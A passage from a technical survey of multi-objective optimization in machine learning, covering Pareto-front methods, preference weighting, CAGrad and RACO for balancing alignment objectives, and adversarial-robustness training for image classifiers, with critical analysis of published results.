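The experiments began with 30 random models and ran two SMG steps twice from each model in every round. The method added altered copies of models only near the widest gaps in the list. It stopped after 1,000 rounds or when the list reached 1,500 models. The user states a preference only after the list is finished. Liu and Vicente's convergence theorems cover a single SMG run, so they don't guarantee that the list will cover the Pareto front.

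Liu and Vicente tried the method on four standard classification datasets. They split each dataset into two groups by a yes-or-no feature and used each group's logistic loss as an objective. The groups conflicted most in svmguide3, where one group has 1,182 examples and the other has 61. The table compares a model trained on the whole dataset with five models from the computed front. Weighting each group's accuracy by its size gives the overall accuracies for those five.

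| Model | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the whole dataset | 79.4% | 23.0% | 76.6% |
| Front, model 1 | 80.6% | 29.5% | 78.1% |
| Front, model 2 | 75.5% | 41.0% | 73.8% |
| Front, model 3 | 64.5% | 55.7% | 64.1% |
| Front, model 4 | 55.4% | 72.1% | 56.2% |
| Front, model 5 | 32.9% | 85.2% | 35.5% |

Going from model 1 to model 3 corrects 16 more examples in the smaller group but adds about 190 errors in the larger one. A developer who wants the groups to have similar accuracy can see both changes before deciding. On the australian dataset, each group's accuracy varies by less than 3 percentage points across the five models, so the choice matters little.

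Model 1 is more accurate than the ordinary model on both groups, but this is weak evidence for the method. Training on the whole dataset minimises a weighted sum of the group losses, with weights proportional to group size, so a fully trained ordinary model should be close to the front too. The difference may arise because training was unfinished, or because training minimises a loss rather than maximising accuracy. Logistic losses are also convex, so a developer could reach this whole front with weighted sums by trying enough weights. Liu and Vicente compared their method with a version that uses exact gradients, and the exact version took 0.94 to 2.5 times as long. All the accuracies are on training data.

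In a follow-up on fairness, Liu and Vicente used prediction loss and a measure of unfairness as the two objectives, and again computed the Pareto front for a decision-maker to choose from.

The method can also handle fronts that a weighted sum cannot trace. Liu and Vicente tested it on 13 artificial problems, several with fronts that bulge outward or break into separate pieces. Exact gradients gave points closer to the true front than stochastic gradients did.

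Storage limits the method to fairly small models. A list of 1,500 networks with a billion parameters each, at four bytes per parameter, would take 6 terabytes. More objectives also require more models. If ten models cover a front with two objectives, a front with five objectives needs about 10,000 models at similar spacing.

Researchers often compare computed fronts by their hypervolume, which the survey by Chen and colleagues describes. The user picks a reference point with poor values on every loss, and the hypervolume is the size of the region between the front and that point. For example, the earlier models A, B and C have losses (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). With a reference point of (1.2, 1.2), A and C alone cover an area of 0.44. Adding B raises it to 0.60, even though minimizing a weighted sum of the losses would never find B.

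The survey also describes methods that learn a continuous set of models in one run. They draw preferences at random during training, and the user can later request a model for any preference. This avoids a long list of separate models, but one set of parameters has to represent every trade-off.

### Picking a knee

A developer who has computed a front but has no firm preference can choose its knee, the point where it bends most sharply. As the first loss rises along the front, the second falls quickly before the knee and slowly after it.

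For the one-parameter losses θ² and (θ − 1)², the front bends most sharply at θ = ½, where both losses are 0.25. But this knee depends on the units. If the developer multiplies the second loss by ten, the knee moves to θ = 0.99, where the losses in their original units are 0.98 and 0.0001. Dividing each loss by its range along the front removes this effect, provided the computed front reaches both ends. Some fronts have no useful knee. For example, moving from A to B lowers helpfulness by 0.6 and raises harmlessness by only 0.4, while moving from C to B lowers harmlessness by 0.6 and raises helpfulness by only 0.4.

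In *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*, Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026) trained with stochastic multi-gradient steps and then used a curvature-based knee to choose a robust model. One objective was the average loss over the examples with the lowest losses, and the other was the average over those with the highest. A version with four objectives split a second criterion, such as fairness, in the same way. Under a shift in the data distribution, their models were more robust than models trained on the ordinary average loss, and their results varied less between tests. Accuracy remained competitive. The comparison changes both the objectives and the selection method, so it can't show how much the knee contributed.

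### Weighting the worst loss instead of the sum

The simplest way for a user to express a preference is as a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. When the losses are combined in a weighted sum, these weights don't set the ratio of the final losses. The survey warns that this direct weighting often produces models that don't match the user's preference.

The Tchebycheff objective applies the weights to the worst loss instead:

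choose θ to minimise [ max over i of wᵢ(fᵢ(θ) − zᵢ) ]

The user supplies a weight wᵢ and a reference value zᵢ for each loss. The reference value is usually the lowest value the loss can reach. The worst-group loss of Sagawa and colleagues is the special case with equal weights and reference values of zero. When two losses conflict, the minimum usually lies where their weighted values are equal, because lowering either one from there would raise the other. With zᵢ = 0 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first loss is then one quarter the size of the second. The table shows what each method gives on the one-parameter losses.

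| Weights | Losses from the weighted sum | Ratio | Losses from the weighted worst loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 to 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.04 and 0.64 | 1 to 16 | 0.11 and 0.44 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 and 0.81 | 1 to 81 | 0.06 and 0.56 | 1 to 9 |

The Tchebycheff objective can also find model B, which minimises it whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625. The survey gives the general theorem that a model is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when some set of weights makes it a minimiser of this objective. A user can therefore reach every part of the front by changing the weights, whatever the front's shape.

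The guarantee is only for *weak* Pareto optimality because the objective depends on just the largest weighted loss. With equal weights, models with losses (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2) tie, although the second dominates the first. If the minimiser is unique, it is Pareto-optimal.

The theorem is about the true minimum, which is harder to reach by gradient descent than the minimum of a weighted sum. The maximum has a kink wherever two weighted losses are equal, and the minimum usually lies at such a kink. According to the survey, reaching an error of ε can take a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², so reducing the error tenfold can take 100 times as many steps. Mini-batches also bias the estimate of the maximum upward. Suppose two weighted losses are both 0.5 and each estimate is independently off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 0.6 in three cases out of four and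 0.4 in the fourth, so it averages 0.55 instead of 0.5.

### Preference vectors and cones

Other methods treat a preference as a region or line in the space of losses. In Pareto multi-task learning, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2019, the user supplies several preference vectors, which divide the space into cones. Each cone contains the loss vectors that are closer in angle to its preference vector than to any other. For example, if the preference vectors point along the first axis, the diagonal and the second axis, a model with losses (0.2, 0.4) falls in the diagonal's cone.

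The algorithm trains one model per cone. It first moves the model into its cone, then takes MGDA-like steps that lower the losses while keeping the model there. The guarantee is local, meaning that the algorithm finds a descent direction unless the model is already Pareto-stationary within the cone. The user doesn't control where in the cone the model ends up.

Mahapatra and Rajan's exact Pareto search (2020) replaces the cone with a line. The user supplies one vector r, and the method looks for a Pareto-optimal model with r₁f₁ = r₂f₂ = … = rₘfₘ. On the one-parameter losses, r = (0.8, 0.2) gives θ = ⅓, the same model as the Tchebycheff objective with those weights. The method lets some losses rise as it moves along the front, because a method that lowered every loss at each step would get stuck on the front before reaching the right ratio. Mahapatra and Rajan prove convergence for differentiable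 losses, but a model with the requested ratio may not exist. For instance, none of A, B and C has a helpfulness loss one quarter of its harmlessness loss.

FERERO, a 2024 framework by Lisha Chen and colleagues, lets users express preferences in two ways. A cone changes which trade-offs count as improvements, and linear conditions constrain the losses, for example by fixing their ratio. Suppose the first one-parameter loss is for helpfulness and the second is for harmlessness, and the user accepts a rise of 1 in the helpfulness loss for a fall of at least 3 in the harmlessness loss. Below θ = ¼, a small increase in θ lowers the harmlessness loss by at least three times as much as it raises the helpfulness loss, so the cone rules out that part of the front and leaves the models from ¼ to 1. The exact-gradient and stochastic versions of FERERO both have convergence guarantees.

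### Adding a pull towards the user's weights

A preference can also act on the step. The mirror descent method of Yang, Lv and colleagues has a version in which the user supplies weights wᵢ and a number μ that sets their influence. Writing g₀ for the weighted gradient w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ, the method aims to step against

λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ + μg₀

with the λᵢ chosen to make this vector as short as possible. This is SDMGrad's rule with μ in place of c, so raising μ moves the method from MGDA towards a weighted sum.

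The vector is zero when the gradients, weighted by (λᵢ + μwᵢ)/(1 + μ), sum to zero. Each final weight is therefore at least μwᵢ/(1 + μ), so the user sets a minimum influence for each objective but not the exact trade-off. For the one-parameter losses with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, training on the weighted sum ends at θ = 0.2. With μ = 1, exact steps stop anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, depending on the starting point, and with μ = 9 the range narrows to 0.18 to 0.28.

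Yang, Lv and colleagues prove that, with mini-batch gradients, the average squared length of this vector shrinks like 1/√K over K training steps. Like SDMGrad's guarantee, the theorem requires K² inner updates before each step. In their benchmark tests without preferences, they used 300 inner updates per step for 100 steps.

### CAGrad: staying near the weighted gradient

CAGrad limits how far the step may depart from gradient descent on the average loss. Let v be the vector to step against, g₀ the average gradient, and c a number from 0 up to but not including 1. CAGrad solves

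choose v to maximise [ min over i of gᵢ · v ], subject to ‖v − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

Loss i falls at the rate gᵢ · v, and the constraint keeps the distance between v and g₀ to at most a fraction c of g₀'s length.

As with MGDA, the dual problem has only one unknown per objective. The smallest of the rates equals the smallest weighted average of them. For given weights pᵢ, let G be the weighted average p₁g₁ + … + pₘgₘ. The vector in the ball with the largest inner product with G lies on the edge, in the direction of G from the centre:

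v = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G/‖G‖

The remaining task is to find the weights that minimise G · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖. For two objectives, this reduces to solving a quadratic equation and checking the endpoints.

This example uses the earlier task gradient (4, 0) and safety gradient (−1, 1), whose average is (1.5, 0.5). For every c in the table, the solution puts all the weight in G on safety. A negative number means the loss rises.

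| c | Vector to step against | Fall in task loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal average) | (1.50, 0.50) | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | (1.16, 0.84) | 4.66 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | (0.94, 1.06) | 3.76 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | (0.49, 1.51) | 1.98 | 1.01 |

CAGrad always reduces the conflict here but doesn't always remove it. Below c = 0.45, the safety loss still rises.

### RACO: user weights and a clipped correction

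Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted CAGrad to language models, with one DPO loss per objective. Their method, RACO, makes two changes. First, g₀ becomes the user's weighted gradient instead of the equal average. Second, RACO limits each weight in the correction to the user's weight for that objective:

p̃ᵢ = min(pᵢ, wᵢ)

It then uses p̃₁g₁ + … + p̃ₘgₘ in place of G. CAGrad helps whichever loss improves least. This is often the loss the user cares about least, so without clipping, the correction can work against the user's stated preference.

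Clipping can have no effect, because RACO rescales the correction to full length afterwards. Suppose the user puts 0.8 on the task and 0.2 on safety, with the same two gradients and c = 0.5. CAGrad's correction then puts all its weight on safety. Clipping changes the correction weights from (0, 1) to (0, 0.2), but rescaling restores the original vector. The safety loss therefore rises at a rate of 0.67 with or without clipping, compared with 2.8 for the plain weighted sum. For two objectives, clipping changes the direction only if both correction weights are positive.

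### Where CAGrad and RACO stop

RACO's main theorem assumes that the losses have smooth gradients. Let F = w₁f₁ + … + wₘfₘ be the user's weighted sum, and let L bound how fast its gradient changes. If the step size α is at most 1/L, every limit point of the run is a stationary point of F and therefore also Pareto-stationary. The rate comes from a short argument that needs only the ball:

F(new) ≤ F(old) − α g₀ · v + (α/2)‖v‖²

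= F(old) + (α/2)(‖v − g₀‖² − ‖g₀‖²)

≤ F(old) − (α/2)(1 − c²)‖g₀‖²

Because DPO losses are never negative, F can't fall by more than its starting value. The smallest squared gradient norm of F over T steps is therefore at most 2F(θ₀)/(α(1 − c²)T), where θ₀ is the starting model.

This argument holds for any v in the ball, even one chosen at random, so the theorem is no evidence that handling conflict helps. Plain gradient descent on F is the case c = 0, and it has the best bound. The values of c that Chen, Li and colleagues used for language models, from 0.4 to 0.8, make the bound 1.2 to 2.8 times as large.

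CAGrad and RACO stop only at stationary points of the weighted sum F, though they can change the path and, when F has several stationary points, which one the run finds. On the one-parameter losses, MGDA stops at θ = 0.9, while CAGrad with equal weights takes shorter steps than gradient descent and continues to θ = ½, raising the second loss on the way. Like the weighted sum, CAGrad and RACO also have difficulty with fronts that bulge outward. A stationary point of F in the middle of a bulge is a maximum of F along the front, so steps that lower F lead away from it, except from unusual starting points.

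A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, the guaranteed fall in F in one step is at least as large for clipped CAGrad as for the unclipped version, and strictly larger when clipping changes the direction and α is below 1/L. The theorem doesn't compare either method with gradient descent on F.

That comparison does appear in a small example in the same paper. The example has two prompts with two possible answers each. For both prompts, the answer that scores better on one objective scores worse on the other. The user's weights are 0.05 and 0.95, and the weighted sum starts at 0.46.

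| Method | Weighted sum after 1 step | Weighted sum after 100 steps | First loss after 100 steps | Second loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on F | 0.42 | 0.20 | 2.87 | 0.06 |
| CAGrad | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| Clipped CAGrad | 0.39 | 0.22 | 2.19 | 0.12 |

The clipped method leads after one step, largely because its correction points in almost the same direction as the weighted gradient and so makes the step longer. After 100 steps, gradient descent has almost reached the lowest possible value of F, about 0.199. F is convex here and has a single minimum, so with exact gradients all three methods would eventually reach the same model. Before then, their trade-offs differ considerably, and CAGrad protects the low-priority first loss most. The balance after a short fine-tuning run could therefore depend on the method.

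RACO computes its gradients from mini-batches, but the proofs treat them as exact. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a stochastic proof would have to control how noise affects the clipping as well as the gradients.

Noisy gradients can stop CAGrad from minimizing the weighted sum. On the one-parameter losses with equal weights, suppose the first gradient is exact and the second is off by +3 or −3 with equal probability. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent still settles around θ = ½ if its steps are small. With c = 0.5, CAGrad takes steps 1.5 times as long as gradient descent's when the sampled gradients agree and half as long when they conflict. These steps no longer cancel out at ½, so the run settles around θ = 0.125, where the losses are 0.02 and 0.77 instead of 0.25 each. Clipping makes no difference in this case. With errors of ±1.5 the run settles around 0.31, and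 with errors of ±0.75 it settles at ½ again, so a developer who relies on the stated weights also needs batches large enough to keep the noise small.

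## What happens when accuracy competes with robustness?

Convergence proofs for multi-gradient methods usually assume that each loss has a smoothly changing gradient and that mini-batches estimate that gradient correctly on average. A robust loss can violate both assumptions because it contains a maximum over alterations of the inputs or over mixtures of the training examples.

### The maximum inside the loss

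For a linear classifier, the maximum has an exact formula. Suppose the classifier labels an image x by the sign of w · x + b, the correct label y is +1 or −1, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most r. The worst attack moves every pixel by the full r in the harmful direction. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, derive the resulting robust loss:

log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b) + r‖w‖₁))

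Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. An absolute value has a kink at zero, so the gradient of the robust loss jumps whenever an entry of w changes sign. The ordinary loss, with r = 0, has no such jumps.

For neural networks, developers use the approximate attack described earlier, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in the pixels. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes the result as "believed sufficiently close to the optimal attack". An attack can miss the worst alteration but can't exceed it, so the estimated robust loss for the examples in the batch can be too low but never too high. When the attack misses, the gradient is also computed for the wrong alteration. Larger batches don't remove this error.

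Chen's 2026 proof for SMG, which assumes smooth losses, indicates how much such an error matters. If every gradient has a persistent error of length e, the bound on the stationarity measure for two objectives can't fall below 8e², however long the run. For an error of 0.1, that limit is 0.08.

### One adversary per objective

Yang and colleagues give each objective a separate adversary, which would have to search over all possible data distributions. That search is impractical, but Lagrangian duality reduces the problem to one extra number per objective.

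Suppose the adversary multiplies the weight of each training example by a factor q. These factors must average 1, and the adversary pays a penalty of τ times the average of (q − 1)². This is a scaled form of the chi-squared divergence, the penalty that Yang and colleagues use in their experiments. If h is the multiplier that enforces the average of 1, the adversary's best choice for an example with loss ℓ is

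q = 1 + (ℓ − h)/(2τ), or 0 if that is negative

The robust loss is then

φ(θ) = min over h of [ h + τ · average of ψ((ℓ − h)/τ) ]

where ψ(s) = s + s²/4 for s ≥ −2, and −1 otherwise. This is an ordinary average over the real data for any fixed h, so a mini-batch estimates it without bias.

For example, suppose two equally common examples have losses of 0 and 2, and τ = 2. The best h is 1, which gives factors of 0.75 and 1.25. The adversary raises the average loss from 1 to 1.25, and subtracting the penalty of 0.125 gives a robust loss of 1.125. As long as no factor reaches zero, the robust loss equals the mean loss plus the variance of the losses divided by 4τ. The robust loss therefore penalises models that do well on most examples and badly on a few.

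The average of q∇ℓ equals the gradient of φ only at the best h. With h = 0, the factors q in the example would be 1 and 1.5, which average 1.25, so the gradient would be wrong. With h = −100, they would be 26 and 26.5. So the computed gradient can be arbitrarily long while h is wrong, even if no single example's gradient is longer than some limit G. Most earlier proofs for stochastic multi-gradient methods assume bounded gradients, so they don't cover this case.

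### Two algorithms and their costs

The first algorithm of Yang and colleagues uses two loops. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Hold the model fixed and take many small gradient steps on each objective's h.
2. Pick three of the resulting values of h at random for each objective, draw three independent mini-batches, and compute three sets of gradients.
3. Use one set to update the model and the other two to update the objective weights, as in MoDo.

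The independent batches remove the bias that squared noise causes. Choosing h at random gives all three sets of gradients the same average error from h's inexactness, so part of that error cancels in the proof.

The goal is a model whose stationarity measure R for the robust losses satisfies √R ≤ ε, up to constants. The proof requires on the order of ε^(−4) iterations, each with on the order of ε^(−4) inner steps, so the total number of samples is of order ε^(−8). Reducing ε tenfold therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by 100 million.

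The second algorithm, Double-Clip MGDA, has no inner loop. Each iteration takes one step on the h values and one step on the model, then updates the objective weights. This works because h need not be exact. The slope of the dual expression with respect to h is 1 minus the average factor q. Moving h to its best value shifts all the factors in the same direction, so their average change equals the size of that slope. Each factor multiplies a gradient of length at most G, so the error in the model's gradient is at most G times the size of the slope. In the example with h = 0, the slope is −0.25 and the error is at most 0.25G. So if a run makes both this slope and the model's gradient small, after weighting across objectives, it has found a nearly stationary model for the true robust losses.

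Clipping limits the damage while h is still wrong. If X is the combined gradient, the algorithm multiplies its step by

min(½, c/‖X‖)

With c = 0.01, the algorithm multiplies a gradient of length 0.01 by ½ and a gradient of length 100 by 0.0001. The step is never longer than 0.01 times the base step size. The algorithm applies the same factors to the terms that update the objective weights, where gradients are multiplied and large errors would otherwise be squared. This also removes the need for double sampling.

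The total number of examples required falls to order ε^(−4), which matches the best SMG bound for ordinary losses. Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many examples. The proof still requires batches that grow like ε^(−2), and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. The stated batch size multiplied by the number of steps scales with the inverse fifth power of the failure probability, so lowering that probability from 10% to 1% multiplies the theoretical number of examples by 100,000.

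In practice, the number of inner steps had little effect on the convergence of the first algorithm, and batches of 256 were stable for the second. Finding h is a convex problem in one variable, which is much easier than the worst-case bound suggests.

### Results on digits and faces

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on images containing two or three handwritten digits, treating recognizing each digit as a separate task. They attacked the test images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the pixels in a single step. The table shows test accuracy at different attack sizes.

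| Method | Two digits, no attack | Two digits, 0.01 | Two digits, 0.08 | Three digits, no attack | Three digits, 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-Clip MGDA | 95.7% | 83.5% | 57.1% | 98.8% | 86.7% |
| MoCo | 94.5% | 77.7% | 56.4% | 98.3% | 83.4% |
| Double-loop MGDA | 92.8% | 72.8% | 51.6% | 97.5% | 79.9% |
| MoDo | 91.1% | 64.1% | 47.5% | 96.5% | 74.8% |
| MGDA | 89.4% | 62.6% | 48.3% | 96.3% | 75.2% |

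Every method in the table minimises the same robust losses, so the results compare solvers and can't show whether robust losses are better than ordinary ones. The winning method also has higher clean accuracy (accuracy without any attack), which accounts for some of its lead. On two digits at the largest attack size, Double-Clip MGDA and MoCo both keep 60% of their clean accuracy.

The attack also doesn't match the training objective. FGSM alters pixels, but the adversary in training can only reweight images already in the data, because the penalty is infinite for any distribution that includes new ones. Because FGSM is a weak attack, these accuracies probably overstate how well the models would withstand a stronger one.

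The second experiment, on CelebA, fits the theory better. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces in which some attributes are much rarer than others. Balanced accuracy, which weights rare and common labels equally, was 89.6% for Double-Clip MGDA, 88.5% for MoCo, 88.0% for the double-loop method and 86.9% for MGDA. Double-Clip MGDA's lead over MoCo is about one percentage point, and the published table gives no measure of variation between runs.

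### Trading the best cases against the worst

The knee-selection study by Giovannelli and colleagues also aims at robustness to changes in the data. Its two objectives are an upper-tail loss, which averages the losses above the p-quantile (the worst tenth of the examples at p = 0.9), and a lower-tail loss, which averages those below its own quantile. The upper-tail loss is also the highest average loss an adversary can cause by reweighting the examples, if it can multiply each example's weight by at most 1/(1 − p).

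If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0 and both tails split at p = 0.5, the lower-tail loss is 0.2 and the upper-tail loss is 1.4. Their average is 0.8, the ordinary loss. In general, when both tails split at the same level, p times the lower-tail loss plus 1 − p times the upper-tail loss equals the ordinary loss. A model that minimises the ordinary loss is therefore already on the Pareto front, so the method can offer a different trade-off between the tails but can't improve both training objectives at once.

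Another difficulty is that the lower-tail objective can be nonconvex even when every example's loss is convex. For example, if two examples have losses θ² and (θ − 1)², the smaller loss has minima at 0 and 1 and a peak between them. Finding a stationary point therefore guarantees less here than in ordinary logistic regression, where the loss is convex.

The upper-tail loss has a dual form with one extra number, here the p-quantile. Giovannelli and colleagues obtain it by sorting the losses, so they need no inner loop. They replace the remaining kink with a smooth curve that becomes sharper during training, then run Pareto-front SMG and locate the knee from the angle each point forms with its two neighbours. They also tried a single SMG run on the Adult dataset, without choosing a trade-off. Where it stopped, the upper-tail loss was much lower than at the knee, but the lower-tail loss was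 markedly higher.

The experiments used logistic regression on German credit records and on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each method ran for 1,500 iterations. Giovannelli and colleagues then changed the share of positive examples in the test set by discarding examples from one class, and repeated each test 30 times.

On both datasets, the knee model's loss varied less across the 30 tests than the ordinary model's, and on Adult this was true at every class share tested. But the comparison uses the ordinary loss for the ordinary model and a weighted average of the two tail losses for the knee model. Halving a loss would divide its variance by four, so a smaller variance on a different loss doesn't establish that the knee model is more stable.

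A second test on Adult gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same unfairness loss for every model. This loss is the squared covariance between a person's gender and the model's score. The test divides the variance of the loss by average accuracy, so lower values are better. The ordinary model did worst at every class share. A knee model trained on accuracy and fairness did better, and the four-objective version, which used both tails of each, did best. Low values should be read with some caution, because a model that gave everyone the same score would have an unfairness loss of zero in every test and so get a perfect result whatever its accuracy.

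### Clean and attacked images as two objectives

Neither of these studies trains on doctored images. The studies that do so usually combine the losses in some other way. Xue and colleagues use a relative of PCGrad. Their method, Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training, computes a gradient g_c from clean images and a gradient g_a from attacked versions of the same images, and measures their disagreement by

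μ = ‖g_c‖ ‖g_a‖ (1 − cosine of the angle between them)

μ is positive whenever the gradients are not parallel, so it doesn't show whether they conflict. For example, two gradients of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have μ = 0.5, even though a small step against either one lowers both losses.

The measure of disagreement, μ, can't exceed half the squared distance between the gradients. To first order, that distance is proportional to how much the attack changes the image, so the bound on μ grows with the square of the attack size. Xue and colleagues checked this on a linear classifier for ones and twos, where the worst attack has an exact formula. As the attack size rose from 0.05 to 0.3, μ rose roughly quadratically, and accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images. They attribute the fall in accuracy to the growing disagreement, but a larger attack also makes the task harder.

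The clean gradient g_c and the adversarial gradient g_a conflict when their inner product is negative, which can happen only if the attack changes the gradient by more than the length of g_c. This condition is easiest to meet late in training, when the model already fits clean images well and g_c is short.

The update rule has one setting, γ. If the cosine between the gradients is at most γ, the method adds just enough of g_c to g_a to make the cosine between the result and g_c equal γ. Otherwise, it uses g_c alone. The table shows the results for γ = 0.8 and gradients of length 1. A negative number means the loss rises.

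| Angle between gradients | Fall in clean loss | Fall in attacked loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 127° | 1.07 | 0 |
| 143° | 0.80 | −0.28 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 |

When the gradients are more than 127 degrees apart, this rule raises the attacked loss even though a common descent direction exists, so it is not a multi-gradient step in MGDA's sense. At 143 degrees, MGDA would lower both losses at a rate of 0.1. The rule favours clean accuracy because Xue and colleagues consider it the higher priority. They also write that the rule avoids getting stuck when the gradients are exactly opposite, but their formula gives a zero step in that case. Any method that requires both losses to fall must do the same.

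The rule's step also changes abruptly at a cosine of 0.8, from almost exactly g_a just below the threshold to g_c just above it. A little mini-batch noise can therefore switch the step from one objective's gradient to the other's.

### A lead that disappears under stronger attacks

Xue and colleagues trained several networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned larger pretrained models on photographs of birds and dogs. They compared the new method with a baseline that used a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked images, trying several settings of each. The new method usually gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although its advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

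The main results for CIFAR-10 are very good. This table compares γ = 0.8 with an equally weighted sum on ResNet-18, a standard small network. The attacks may change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, unless the table gives another limit.

| Test | Conflict-aware method | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| FGSM | 76.5% | 51.9% |
| PGD | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| PGD, changes of up to 32 | 70.3% | 38.8% |
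| AutoPGD | 63.0% | 40.0% |

In the fourth row, making the attack four times as large lowered the conflict-aware model's accuracy by only 4 percentage points, which suggests that PGD missed harmful alterations that existed. This can happen even if a network is not robust, when its gradients give the attacker little useful information. This problem is called gradient masking.

AutoAttack, a harder test, runs a fixed set of attacks, some of which don't use the network's gradients, and counts a prediction as correct only if it stays correct under every attack. In an appendix to the same paper, AutoAttack reduces the conflict-aware model's accuracy to 35.2%. With γ = 0.9, accuracy is 90.1% on clean images, 70.2% under PGD and 24.7% under AutoAttack. The tables give no matching AutoAttack result for the weighted sum on this network.

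The conflict-aware method's apparent gain in robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. When the limit is on the overall length of the alteration to an image, the method leads the weighted sum by 67.0% to 52.2% under the untargeted AutoPGD attack. Under the targeted version, which pushes an image towards a particular wrong class, the two are nearly level, at 53.6% and 53.3%. With twice the allowed length, the weighted sum is slightly ahead under the targeted attack, at 27.6% to 26.1%.

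Xue and colleagues offer a test with the Square attack, which uses no gradients, as evidence against gradient masking. Under this attack, the conflict-aware model was 73.4% accurate and the weighted-sum model 68.1%. But a network with no adversarial training was 70.3% accurate, so the attack is too weak to settle whether masking occurred.

### Weighted sums under other names

Hotegni and Peitz (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning*, propose a method called MOREL. One objective encourages the network to represent a clean image and its attacked version similarly, and to group images of the same class together. The other is an existing robust loss, such as TRADES. MOREL combines them by conic scalarization:

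k₁(L₁ − a₁) + k₂(L₂ − a₂) + γ[(L₁ − a₁) + (L₂ − a₂)]

The constants aᵢ don't affect the gradient, so this is an ordinary weighted sum with weights k₁ + γ and k₂ + γ. In the main experiments, the weights are 0.10002 and 0.90002. An appendix reports that conic scalarization gives better robustness than a weighted sum, but with such a small γ the two train on practically the same loss. The improvement more likely comes from random variation or some other difference between the runs.

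On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, adding MOREL to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 79.0% to 80.0% and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.9% to 50.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 52.7% to 56.6%, but accuracy under the same attack fell from 26.2% to 25.9%. MOREL used batches of eight images, while the baselines kept their original settings. Hotegni and Peitz found that MOREL's robustness declines with larger batches, so batch size may account for part of the difference.

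The paper's AutoAttack results are not credible. It reports accuracies of around 70% on CIFAR-10, 20 points above its PGD results, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. For one MOREL model, the main table gives 69.9% under AutoAttack, while a later table gives 45.3%, which is the model's score under the Square attack alone. Another attack reduces the model's accuracy to 40.6%, so its true robust accuracy can't be higher.

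*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trains against several kinds of attack, choosing one at each iteration. It favours attacks that recently produced fast progress without worsening the losses under the others. It then trains on a fixed mixture of clean and attacked losses, as TRADES does. The method accounts for conflict between attacks when it selects one, but it never combines their gradients into a common descent direction.

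### Robust accuracy in 2026

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as hard to handle, but notes that additional unlabelled data can make better combinations of the two achievable. Architecture also affects the trade-off. In *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*, Ou, Xie and colleagues (2022) searched for network designs that lower both the clean and the attacked loss. Among the designs they compared under identical adversarial training, their best had the highest clean accuracy and the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

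*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports recent AutoAttack results for the methods in this table, all trained on CIFAR-10 with the same medium-sized network. PGD training uses only attacked images. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also computes the gradient after a small harmful change to the network's parameters.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.0% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
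| TRADES, middle setting | 84.2% | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 56.5% | 51.1% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.8% | 56.5% | 51.3% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.8% | 59.2% | 50.0% |

With a larger network, AutoAttack accuracy is 51.8% for PGD training, 53.5% for AWP and 54.0% for ExGrad with R = 0.8. These results come from one training recipe and are not records, but all three are well above the conflict-aware method's 35.2%, which was obtained with a different network.

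ExGrad combines the gradients from clean images, attacked images, and AWP. It takes a small trial step along each gradient, measures how far the attacked images move from the decision boundary, and undoes the step. It then chooses the coefficients that should improve these margins most, giving extra weight to images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong. The coefficients must add to 1 but may be negative. The setting R limits their size, so the clean coefficient can go no lower than about −0.12 at R = 0.8 and −0.53 at R = 1.2.

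In training, the coefficient on the clean gradient quickly became negative in almost every batch. This can't happen in MGDA, whose weights are never negative, and ExGrad doesn't require every loss to fall. The full step still usually pointed towards lower clean loss, because the other two gradients overlap with the clean one.

Ye and colleagues found that mild subtraction improved accuracy under PGD more than dropping the clean gradient. The evidence from AutoAttack is weaker. Raising R from 0.8 to 1.2 increased PGD accuracy by 2.7 percentage points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3 points and clean accuracy by 4. At R = 0.8, the gain over AWP under AutoAttack was 0.2 points on the medium-sized network, which is within the variation between runs. The gain was clearer on CIFAR-100, at 1.75 points under AutoAttack and 3.84 on clean images.

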